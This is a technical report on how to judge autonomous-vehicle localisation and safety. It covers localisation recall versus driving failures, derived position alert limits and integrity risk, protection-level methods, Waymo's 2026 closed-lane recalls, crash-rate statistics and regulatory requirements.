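Suomela and colleagues first measured recall while the car steered by its true position, so that every system saw the same images. They used three pairs of limits on position and orientation error: 0.25 m and 2 degrees, 0.5 m and 5 degrees, and 5 m and 10 degrees. Then they let the car steer by its own position estimates. When a localisation error made it crash, they counted a failure and put the car back on the route just before the crash point. They drove each route five times in each condition and reported failures per kilometre. With wheel sensors alone,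 the car had 17.9 failures per kilometre in the first town and 9.8 in the second.

They repeated the test at 11 levels of light, from full sun (level 0) to near darkness (level 10). The table gives some results from the first town for SuperPoint, a neural network that describes visual details, and SIFT, a method from 1999. Both used the same retrieval method.

| System and light level | Within 0.25 m, 2° | Within 0.5 m, 5° | Within 5 m, 10° | Failures per km |
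|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint, level 8 | 86.2% | 90.8% | 96.1% | 1.8 |
| SuperPoint, level 10 | 56.4% | 60.4% | 68.1% | 12.3 |
| SIFT, level 2 | 84.4% | 87.7% | 97.5% | 2.8 |
| SIFT, level 4 | 87.2% | 89.8% | 97.4% | 6.3 |
| SIFT, level 8 | 21.9% | 27.0% | 34.4% | 32.5 |
| SIFT, level 10 | 5.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% | 19.9 |

Systems with higher recall generally had fewer failures, and Suomela and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. But systems with similar recall could drive very differently. The recall of SuperPoint at level 8 and SIFT at level 4 was within two percentage points on all three pairs of limits, yet the car failed more than three times as often with SIFT. On the two stricter pairs, SIFT had slightly higher recall at level 4 than at level 2, but it had more than twice as many failures at level 4. Since the car repeated the same route, some of these failures may have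 happened at the same few places.

In very poor light, less accurate estimates led to fewer crashes. Between levels 8 and 10, SIFT's recall fell from 22% to 6% under the strictest limits, but its failures fell from 32.5 to 19.9 per kilometre. At level 8, many estimates were wrong by less than 20 m, so the filter accepted them and the car steered by them. At level 10, the filter rejected more of them because they were too far off, and the car relied mainly on its wheel sensors. Recall counts both kinds of error as misses.

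Suomela and colleagues conclude that in the first town, the camera improved on wheel sensors alone only if more than 60% of estimates were within 0.25 m and 2 degrees. A rise from 40% to 50%, they say, would be almost meaningless. Their table contains exceptions. SuperPoint at level 10 had only 56% of estimates within those limits, but still reduced failures from 17.9 to 12.3 per kilometre. With the other retrieval method, it had 44% within the limits and the car had 14.6 failures per kilometre. The threshold evidently depends on which system makes the errors, and probably on how large they are.

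SuperPoint also did best when the viewpoint or weather changed. When Suomela and colleagues raised the camera and tilted it down, SuperPoint remained better than wheel sensors at every height they tried, while the other systems lost their advantage at much lower heights. In fog, only SuperPoint ever did better than wheel sensors.

They also found that the car moved 0.54 to 0.78 m, depending on the system, while the system computed its position. That is more than the two stricter position limits allow. The delay did little harm on straight roads, where the error was nearly all in the direction of travel, but it mattered more in turns. At 30 metres per second, the car would move 4 to 6 m during the same delays.

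The study was an early attempt to link localisation accuracy to actual driving, and its figures are no guide to what a road car needs today. The car was slow, the tests did not examine the effect of other traffic, and only crashes counted as failures, so drifting out of the lane did not count. Suomela and colleagues expected their results to be too optimistic because simulated images are easier to match than real ones. The 8.5% wheel drift has the opposite effect, because it made it easier to improve the position estimate with a camera. In the Boreas tests, most odometry systems drifted by less than 1% on most routes. With odometry that accurate, a camera would probably need a recall well above 60% to help at all.

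A later simulation of small-scale race cars showed that the effect of a position error also depends on the planner. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024) compared laps driven on the true position with laps driven on an estimate from simulated sensors. It tested two planners at friction values from 0.5 to 1.0, with higher friction allowing higher speeds. One planner follows a racing line calculated in advance, and it finished its laps at every friction value with either kind of position. The other continually recalculates its path. It also finished at every value with the true position, but with the estimated position it finished only at values up to 0.6.

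## How large a position error is safe

A localisation score only shows whether a car is safe if someone has worked out how large an error the car can tolerate and how often the error may exceed that limit. Reid and colleagues calculated both for American roads, using crash statistics and the dimensions of cars and lanes. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning*, a survey by Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), still cites their figures as the requirements for automated driving.

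### From road deaths to a failure rate

Reid and colleagues set a target for self-driving cars of 0.025 deaths per 100 million miles, the average for commercial aviation between 2010 and 2015. In 2016, 37,461 people died on American roads, or 1.18 per 100 million miles driven. Reid and colleagues call their target a hundredfold improvement, though their figures give about fiftyfold. They reason that driver error causes about 94% of crashes and vehicle faults only about 2%, so software as reliable as the rest of the car would bring most of the gain.

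They then divided up the permitted risk:

1. The target is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile.
2. About 1 reported crash in 172 is fatal. They assume 1 in 100, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile.
3. Half of these go to the vehicle's hardware and half to the driving software, so each may fail 10⁻⁸ times per mile.
4. Localisation gets a tenth of the software's share, or 10⁻⁹ per mile, because its errors carry through to planning and control.
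5. At speeds of 10 to 85 miles per hour, that is 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. They use 10⁻⁸.

A car that met this target would have one localisation failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous driving. The rate matches the strictest level in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems.

### From lane widths to limits

The alert limit is the largest position error considered safe. Reid and colleagues set a separate limit for each direction, based on the largest ordinary passenger vehicle, 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long. This vehicle has 0.75 m to spare on each side when centered in a straight freeway lane 3.6 m wide.

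It has less room in a bend, because a straight vehicle doesn't fit a curved lane as well. Imagine a box around the vehicle that includes the room for error on every side. If the lane has width w and radius r, and the box has length y, the widest box that fits has width

x = √[(r + w/2)² − (y/2)²] + w/2 − r

The limits are the room between the vehicle and the box:

lateral limit = (x − vehicle width) / 2

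longitudinal limit = (y − vehicle length) / 2

A longer box has to be narrower, so allowing more error along the road means allowing less error across it. On freeways the effect is small, and Reid and colleagues chose a longitudinal limit of 1.5 m, less than half the length of a small car, so that cars could find exits and share their positions with one another. This limit makes the box 8.8 m long. In the tightest bend they considered, with a radius of 150 m, the box can be 3.54 m wide, which gives a lateral limit of 0.72 m.

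Local streets have narrower lanes and sharper bends. In a 90-degree turn, an error along the old road becomes an error across the new one, so the limits along and across the road are set equal. For a lane 3.0 m wide on a bend with a 20 m radius, both limits are 0.33 m.

The vertical limit has to be small enough for the position estimate to identify which level of a multi-level junction the car is on. American standards recommend at least 4.4 m of clearance between levels. An error of half that would put the estimate midway between two roads, so the limit is a third of the clearance, or 1.47 m.

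Heading errors use up some of this room, since they swing the ends of the car towards the lane lines. As a rule of thumb, the lateral position error plus the vehicle's length times the angle error in radians must stay within the lateral limit. With 1.5 degrees allowed for the angle, that takes 5.8 × 0.026 = 0.15 m out of the 0.72 m and leaves 0.57 m. The final limits are below, with the accuracy required 95% of the time in brackets:

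| | Lateral | Longitudinal | Vertical | Heading, roll and pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 0.57 m (0.20) | 1.40 m (0.48) | 1.30 m (0.43) | 1.5° (0.51) |
| Local streets | 0.29 m (0.10) | 0.29 m (0.10) | 1.40 m (0.48) | 0.5° (0.17) |

On a freeway, an error of 1 m along the lane is acceptable, but the same error across the lane is nearly twice the limit and can put the side of the largest vehicle 0.25 m into the next lane. Euclidean position error can therefore rank an unacceptable estimate above an acceptable one. An estimate at the limit in all three directions is acceptable with a total error of 2.0 m, while one with a purely sideways error of 0.6 m is not.

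Smaller vehicles have more room. The lateral freeway limit is 0.72 m for a mid-size car and 0.40 m for a six-wheel pickup truck.

### Why a 0.57 m limit requires 0.20 m accuracy

The figures in brackets are based on a normal distribution of errors, in which the chance of an error more than 5.73 standard deviations from zero is 10⁻⁸. For 5.73 standard deviations to equal 0.57 m, the standard deviation has to be about 0.10 m. Since 95% of normal errors are within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, 95% of the errors have to be below 0.20 m.

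Setting the limit at 5.73 standard deviations treats a rate per hour as if it were a share of all estimates. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the risk of a single estimate from the risk over a whole journey. Reid and colleagues recommend up to 200 position updates a second, or 720,000 an hour. If all those errors were independent, the limit would have to be 7.7 standard deviations out. But the tails of a normal distribution are so thin that even this would only tighten the 95% requirement from 0.20 to 0.15 m.

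The assumption of normal errors matters far more. Here are three systems that look equally accurate 95% of the time:

| Distribution of lateral errors | 95% of errors are below | Share of errors beyond 0.57 m |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 m | 1 in 100 million |
| Normal, but 1 estimate in 1,000 comes from a state with five times the spread | 0.20 m | 1 in 4,000 |
| Double exponential (large errors become rarer at a slower rate) | 0.20 m | 1 in 6,400 |

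The second system's error exceeds the limit about 25,000 times as often as the first's, for a total of nearly one second in every hour. Its error exceeds 2.2 m only once in 100 million estimates.

Real errors often have this pattern because positioning systems switch between good and bad states. Reid, Pervez and colleagues (2019), in *Standalone and RTK GNSS on 30,000 km of North American Highways*, recorded 355 hours of driving with a survey-grade satellite receiver that also used motion sensors and corrections from base stations. Its sideways uncertainty was at most 0.18 m for 68% of the time, 0.73 m for 95% and 2.60 m for 99%. A normal distribution with the same 68% figure would give about 0.35 m at 95% and 0.46 m at 99%. The receiver was accurate to centimetres when it could use the corrections fully, to decimetres when it could use them partly, and to metres when it lost them or something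 blocked the signals. These uncertainties are the receiver's own estimates, so the true errors may have been different.

Engineers deal with heavy tails by overbounding, which means replacing the real distribution with a simpler one that makes large errors at least as likely. A normal distribution wide enough to cover the rare large errors also overstates the ordinary ones. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a normal curve only for the tails and a more sharply peaked curve for the centre. Compared with earlier methods, this reduced the average bound on vertical position error by 15% for symmetrical errors and by 21% to 47% for lopsided ones. Even so, a system with heavy tails still needs a much wider bound than its everyday accuracy suggests.

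### Knowing when the position is wrong

A car can't measure its true position error as it drives, because it has no more accurate position to compare with. It can instead compute a protection level, a bound that the error should almost never exceed, and compare that with the alert limit. If the protection level is above the limit, the position is "unavailable", and the car has to rely on something else, slow down or stop.

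Integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds the safe limit, called the alert limit, without a warning. Yan and colleagues' definition includes a deadline for the warning, called the time to alert. A failure occurs if the system presents the position as usable, the error exceeds the alert limit, and no effective warning comes in time, regardless of the average error.

Testers who have a reference position can check all this on a Stanford diagram, which plots the true error on the horizontal axis against the protection level on the vertical axis. The alert limit and the diagonal, where the error equals the protection level, divide it into regions. With the 0.57 m lateral limit, they are:

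| Region | Protection level | True error | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | The bound holds and the position is usable |
| Misleading | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still safe |
| Hazardously misleading | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | The error is unsafe and the car has no warning |
| Unavailable | 0.9 m | 0.2 m or 0.8 m | The bound holds but is too wide for the car to use the position |
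| Unavailable and misleading | 0.9 m | 1.2 m | The bound is wrong, but the car has been told not to use the position |

A system can avoid every misleading region by always reporting a huge protection level. In *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a basic satellite method whose horizontal protection level averaged 193 m among the tall buildings of Hong Kong. The error never exceeded the protection level, but the position was never usable, even with an alert limit of 15 m.

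The danger region can also be empty by luck. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, note that the usual plot uses all visible satellites together, so good signals can mask the error from a bad one. They recalculated the position for every combination of four or more satellites. For one day in the Canary Islands, the usual plot of a European test system showed no misleading positions, while the new plot showed a huge number. A car with some satellites blocked from view could have calculated one of those misleading positions.

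### Two systems with the same average error

Suppose System A always has a lateral error of 0.100 m. System B has an error of 0.099 m, except for one second in every hour when it is 3 m off. Both have a mean error of 0.100 m and a 95th percentile of about 0.10 m. Even System B's root mean square error is only 0.11 m.

But System B's position error exceeds the freeway limit once an hour, 100 million times as often as the target allows. If a car responded to the false position by accelerating sideways at 3 metres per second squared, it would move 1.5 m in that second, more than the 0.8 m that the example car from earlier sections has to spare.

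The danger depends on whether the car gets a warning. If System B's protection level rises to 4 m during the bad second, the position is unavailable 0.03% of the time, and the car can use its motion sensors for that second. If the protection level stays at 0.3 m, the position is hazardously misleading. The errors are identical in both cases, so any accuracy score would be the same.

The deadline for the warning also matters. Saleh and colleagues cite a requirement for locating pedestrians and other vulnerable road users that allows one second for the warning. Under that rule, System B's error might end before it counted as a failure, although a car moving at 30 m/s would travel 30 m in that second.

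### Looser limits for driver assistance

*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) extended the method to driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. Reid, Neish and Manning, who wrote the paper, all worked at Xona Space Systems, a satellite-navigation company with a commercial interest in demand for precise positioning.

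They assumed that the driver would fail to catch 40% of the system's failures, based on studies in which people failed to take over 37% of the time. If the system itself failed as often as a human driver does today, about 1.6 times per million miles, fatal crashes would fall by a factor of 2.5. They again allotted a tenth of the risk to localisation, which allows about 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a hundred times the rate for a fully self-driving car. If errors follow a normal distribution, the limit is then 4.89 standard deviations from the mean.

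They also set limits for systems that only need to know which road or which lane the car is in. These are the lateral limits, with 95% accuracy in brackets:

| What the system has to know | Freeways | Local streets |
|---|---|---|
| Which road | 2.26 m (0.90) | 1.93 m (0.77) |
| Which lane | 1.11 m (0.44) | 0.89 m (0.36) |
| Where in the lane | 0.41 m (0.16) | 0.21 m (0.08) |

The 2022 freeway limit for lane position is 0.41 m, tighter than the 0.57 m of 2019, although the permitted failure rate is much higher. The limit is tighter because part of the total error allowance is now reserved for map errors, which the 2019 figures left out. The total is 0.58 m, and because map and localisation errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, an equal split gives 0.58 / √2 = 0.41 m each.

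### Do the assumptions hold?

The 2019 limits apply to the car's position relative to the map, so they keep the car in its lane only if the map places the lane correctly. The 2022 division allows for map errors by dividing by √2, which is correct only for the spread of independent random errors. A lane mapped 0.41 m out of place is wrong by that amount for every car that passes. If a car's own estimate is also off by 0.41 m in the same direction, the total error is 0.82 m. Failures would then cluster on badly mapped stretches, where the same map error could affect many cars.

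Independence matters even more when developers use one system to back up another. Reid, Neish and Manning propose combining satellite positioning, which works best under open sky, with sensors that match the surroundings to a map, which work best where landmarks are plentiful. Suppose each fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if 1% of failures have a common cause, such as a faulty motion sensor that both systems use, the probability is about 10⁻⁷, which is a thousand times higher and above the target for a self-driving car.

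Errors can also persist from one moment to the next. In one of Hu and colleagues' drives, the position was off by an average of 7.2 m north–south and 2.7 m east–west, probably because the atmosphere delayed the satellite signals. The system modelled errors as random and centred on zero, so at most 0.3% of horizontal errors should have exceeded three standard deviations, but 79% did.

The failure target comes from aviation, and its calculation uses several round numbers, some of them cautious. For example, it treats every localisation failure as an incident with a 1 in 100 chance of being fatal, but a car that drifts slightly over the line on an empty road usually does no harm. However, the choice of target has little effect on the position error allowed. The alert limits depend on the size of the road and the car, and a target ten times looser would change the 95% accuracy requirement only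 from 0.20 to 0.21 m.

The target determines how much evidence developers need. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, a test fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years. Reid and colleagues accept that road testing alone can't prove such a rate, so any claim to meet it depends on a model of the errors, including its assumptions about how often very large errors occur.

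The derivation also treats steering as perfect, leaving all the spare room for errors in position and orientation. If steering error takes the car 0.2 m from its intended line, only 0.37 m of the 0.57 m is left for localisation error.

Many cars steer by lane lines that they detect with cameras. A camera that measures the distance to the line can keep a car centred even if the car's position on the map is off by 1 m. Reid and colleagues count cameras as part of localisation, so their limit applies to the car's best combined estimate of its place in the lane. The error from a satellite receiver or a map-matching system alone can exceed that limit without making the car unsafe.

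Lane cameras have weaknesses too. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that sharp bends and the condition of the lane markings contributed most to failures, followed by weather and lighting. Bends also leave the least room for position error, so a car whose camera loses the lines there needs an accurate position.

### Protection levels in 2026

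Satellite positioning has the most developed methods for computing protection levels, because aviation has needed them for decades. Hu and colleagues adapted one for cars that combine satellite signals with motion sensors. It considers possible faults in one satellite, in a whole constellation such as GPS, or in two of these at once. For each fault, it calculates how far the position would move without the suspect signals. If the position moves too far, the system reports that it has no valid protection level. Otherwise it looks for the smallest bound L, in each direction, that keeps this risk within its target:

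risk = 2Q((L − b₀) / σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((L − Tₘ − bₘ) / σₘ)

Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed error is more than z standard deviations above zero. The first term covers driving without a fault, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the position error and b₀ is an allowance for constant errors. The sum covers the faults, where pₘ is the probability of each fault and Tₘ is the largest shift in position that could pass the fault test. The accuracy of the result depends on these inputs. Hu and colleagues took the fault probabilities from aviation work and chose the allowance for constant errors themselves.

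They tested the method on two drives in Hong Kong:

| | Main road route | Dense city streets |
|---|---|---|
| Average horizontal protection level | 12.9 m | 26.0 m |
| Time with a usable position (15 m alert limit) | 87.7% | 20.8% |
| Valid protection levels that the error exceeded | 0 of 1,310 | 0 of 1,241 |

The position error never exceeded the bounds, but even the smaller average bound is more than twenty times the 0.57 m limit. The system used ordinary satellite ranges, without the corrections that give centimetre accuracy. Hu and colleagues chose the 15 m limit for uses much less demanding than steering, such as road charging.

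The perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because errors persisted for a minute or so. The 1,310 horizontal results on the main road were therefore equivalent to only about 24 independent ones. Hu and colleagues' target was a failure rate of one in ten million, but they calculate that such small samples can't rule out a rate of 7% to 32% per independent sample, depending on the drive and direction.

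EGNOS, the European service that improves satellite positioning for aircraft, defines the horizontal protection level as the radius of a circle. This suits an aircraft, which may need the same clearance on all sides. But a car on a freeway can tolerate a longitudinal error of 1.40 m and a lateral error of only 0.57 m, and a circle that guarantees the lateral limit would have to bound the longitudinal error at 0.57 m too.

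Cameras and lidar can place a car within centimetres, but methods for bounding their errors are less mature. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) notes that earlier ways of estimating a camera system's uncertainty did not account for specific faults or give a bound that could be compared with an alert limit in real time. The paper adapts the satellite approach to the image points that camera systems use to calculate their position. According to Saleh and colleagues, the mobile standards body 3GPP has also added an integrity framework to its specifications for cellular positioning.

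*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes using roadside cameras and vibration-sensing optical fibres to locate cars in road tunnels, where satellite signals are blocked. It calls its error bound only a "candidate" protection level. To call it a protection level without that qualifier, the system's developers would have to show how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports that a position is safe, and how quickly it gives a warning.

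## What crashes and recalls on the road show

A tight and reliable protection level means that a car's position estimate is accurate, but the car may still fail to detect that a lane is closed. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the cars had lost their position.

### Eleven cars in closed lanes

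On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls of its driving software with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo owns the cars and updates their software itself, so a recall doesn't necessarily take them off the road.

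The first recall, number 26E-086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the recall report, which lists at least eight cases of cars entering such lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven cases. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its robotaxi service off freeways in the meantime.

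That makes eight entries in 37 days before the update and three in the three days after it. But the entries are not independent. The cars run similar software, so if one fails to recognise a closure, the next is likely to miss it too. The update didn't solve the problem, but we can't tell whether it made entries rarer without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

Before the company filed the recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic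 break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

The DMV also pointed to earlier incidents, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes in more detail. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

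Waymo began updating the 3,871 affected vehicles on 16 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and the next series of entries began on 1 October.

Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the June recall was the third case in which a quick fix had led to further incidents. The earlier two involved flooded roads and stopped school buses. Koopman thinks Waymo should have started a full investigation after the first construction-zone entry on 11 April.

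### A perfect score in a closed lane

Suppose the example car is on a freeway, in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, and its position estimate is 5 cm off. Cones close the lane ahead. A human driver would move one lane to the left within three seconds, but the car's plan is to pass between two cones and continue straight at the same forward speed. The distance scores described so far would give these results:

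| Measurement | Result for the plan |
|---|---|
| Position error | 0.05 m, far inside the 0.57 m freeway limit |
| Distance from the middle of the mapped lane | 0 m |
| FDE, compared with a drive recorded before the closure | 0 m |
| FDE, compared with a human who changed lanes | 3.5 m |

Three of the four are close to perfect. Only the last shows a problem, and it depends on a recording from the day of the closure. Even then, an FDE of 3.5 m is ambiguous, because this plan, which could kill a road worker, has the same FDE as the safe lane change in the earlier NAVSIM example.

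NAVSIM's checks might do no better, because the closed lane is still part of the drivable area on the map and a car that passes between the cones hits nothing. If the crew and their vehicles are more than four seconds ahead, the plan could get full marks for safety. Waymo's rated trajectories would do better, because people watching the video would see the cones. If all three rated trajectories changed lanes, the plan would be outside their trust regions and get the minimum score of 4 out of 10.

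These results are for an imagined car. Neither the June recall report nor the published accounts of the November recall give position errors or distances from a planned path for the real cars. The example illustrates how a car can follow its lane precisely and still be in the wrong place, but it isn't evidence of how accurately Waymo's cars were driving at the time. The causes Waymo gave in June concern recognising the construction zone and deciding how to respond to it, which are separate tasks from localisation.

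A better map could make distance from the assigned path more useful. If someone marks a closure in advance and redraws the lane around it, a car that enters the closed lane will be 3.5 m from its assigned path. Waymo's June remedy included such changes for planned construction zones. But crews also close lanes at short notice, and a police officer can close one by stopping a car across it. In its report on the June events, the news site TNW criticized the cars for failing to detect cones and signs on a highway Waymo had already mapped (*Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*), but a map made before the work started couldn't have shown them.

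### The right path at the wrong time

The second November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

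A car that sets off too early can still follow exactly the right path, in which case its cross-track distance is zero. Displacement error would show the mistake if the reference driver had stayed still, since a car accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared would be 6.75 m away after three seconds. The error would be the same if an officer waved the human driver on and the car stayed still while the human accelerated at that rate. Setting off too early can cause a collision in the middle of the junction, while hesitating usually holds up the traffic behind.

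Two earlier Waymo recalls also involved cars that continued when they should have stopped or waited. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Measuring the car's position in its lane would not have revealed either fault.

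Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder when it tried to pass the traffic break. A check on distance from the lane edge would have caught that. But the main fault was trying to pass the police at all, which the car could have done without crossing a solid line, with a free lane beside them.

### A recall for crossing the centre line

Some failures, such as leaving the lane, do show up in distance measurements. In December 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because their software could take them over the yellow centre line at or near junctions, or stop them in front of oncoming traffic.

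A lateral measure would have helped if it recorded the worst moment, because a brief swing over the centre line barely changes an average. The smallest distance from the car's side to the centre line would show such a swing. The centre line is also a better reference than a human driver's path, because people swing wide near junctions too, and a planner that copied them closely would score well. The measure doesn't depend on a collision, so a developer could count every crossing in millions of miles of driving logs and correct the software before anyone got hurt.

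Counting line crossings doesn't identify their cause. A car may cross the line because its position estimate was wrong, its planned path took a turn wide, or its controller steered badly. To tell these apart, the developer has to compare the car's true path with its planned path and its estimated position. Some crossings are justified, for example when a lorry blocks the lane.

Recall counts can understate how much position errors matter, because recalls cover only the faults that remain after testing. If developers find most localisation and lane-keeping errors early, partly by measuring distances, few will reach the road, and the remaining failures will mostly be of other kinds. Although the Waymo recalls show what distance scores can miss, they can't be used to estimate how many crashes accurate positioning has prevented.

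### Crashes per million miles

The most direct measure of safety is how often a fleet crashes:

crash rate = number of crashes / millions of miles driven

Companies usually report the percentage reduction in crash rate from a human benchmark, which is 1 − (fleet's rate / human rate). The figures Reid and colleagues used for their position limits imply roughly two reported crashes per million miles on American roads, most of them minor. Serious crashes are much rarer, so the rate depends heavily on which crashes it includes.

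Waymo uses this measure to answer its critics. It says its technology outperforms statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces injury crashes. By June 2026, according to TNW, its cars had driven more than 170 million autonomous miles, with a claimed 13-fold (about 92%) reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse. In November, Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gave the claimed reductions as 95% for serious crashes and 82% for injury crashes.

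These reductions are large, and even a serious crash rate half the human one would be strong evidence in the company's favour. Crash rates also reflect everything that contributed to the outcome, including perception, planning, steering and the behaviour of other drivers, which no distance score does.

None of the eleven closed-lane entries caused a collision, so they don't affect the crash rate. Waymo and California can therefore both be right, one about the crash record and the other about the construction zones. The overall rate is also weak evidence about safety on freeways, because Waymo probably drove most of its miles on other roads. It began offering freeway rides only in November 2025 and suspended them twice in the following year.

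The number of serious crashes is also small. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles on comparable roads, or 34 in 170 million miles. If a robotaxi fleet has three over the same distance, its rate is 91% lower, but with so few crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 74% to 98%. One more crash would lower the estimate to 88%. Even a 74% reduction would be a large improvement, so the uncertainty matters more for comparing two robotaxi companies than for comparing a good one with human drivers.

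Choosing the human benchmark is harder. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and risk also varies by city and time of day, so the human figures have to come from similar driving. Robotaxis also record every light contact, while people often settle minor scrapes without telling the police. This makes robotaxis look worse for minor crashes, which is one reason to concentrate on injuries. The main concern with injury comparisons is that the company publishing them also chooses the method, although outsiders can check much of the work against official crash reports.

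Investigators examine individual events as well as rates. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA is looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after the company said it had applied the remedy. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### 275 million miles without a death

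Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive an enormous number of miles to show anything about them. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

If a fleet's true rate is p, and each mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of driving n miles without a death is

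(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than p, the fleet has to drive so far that a record without deaths would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would take about 12.5 years. Any death during the test raises the requirement:

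| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Waymo had driven 170 million miles by June 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would be too short to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The confidence would be 84%. At 95% confidence, we could conclude only that the rate was below about 1.8 per 100 million miles.

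The calculation shows that a fleet is better than the benchmark, but not by how much. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving if the rate is close to the human one.

Fleets are now large enough to reach the lower figure quite quickly. If 4,488 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 20 months. But the software changes in the meantime. Waymo updated its cars in June and again in November, and at 100 miles a day per car, the fleet would have driven about 70 million miles between the two updates. If little has changed, miles driven with the old software are still evidence about the new version, but it is hard to say how much, and a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. Moving to new roads raises the same problem, because a hundred million miles on city streets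 can't establish how safely a car will drive through a freeway construction zone.

Developers can learn sooner from more frequent events. If human drivers have one crash of a certain kind per million miles, about three million miles without such a crash are enough to show that self-driving cars have a lower rate. Lane departures, hard braking and entries into closed lanes may provide evidence even sooner. But someone has to show that fewer of these events means fewer injuries, as with distance scores.

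### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. The car must stay in its lane, and its front tyres must not cross the outer edge of a lane marking. The system must also aim for a stable position within the lane, to avoid confusing other drivers. The regulation gives no lateral limit in metres, so the room the car has within the lane depends on the widths of both.

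Other distances in the regulation concern the traffic around the car. At 60 km/h, a car must keep at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle in front. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car has to avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is longer than

(difference in speed in metres per second) / 12 + 0.35 seconds

The time to collision is measured from the moment the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower than the self-driving car, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The regulation sets no limit on how far the car may deviate from a human driver's trajectory, or on the error in its estimate of its own position.

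Regulation 157 also lists road construction among the unplanned events that trigger a request for the human driver to take over. A robotaxi has no human driver, so its software has to handle the construction or stop safely.

In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems. It would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and to monitor the cars once they are on the road. It sets no pass mark for distance from a reference path. A manufacturer could still use position errors as evidence, but would have to explain why they were small enough for the roads the cars would use.

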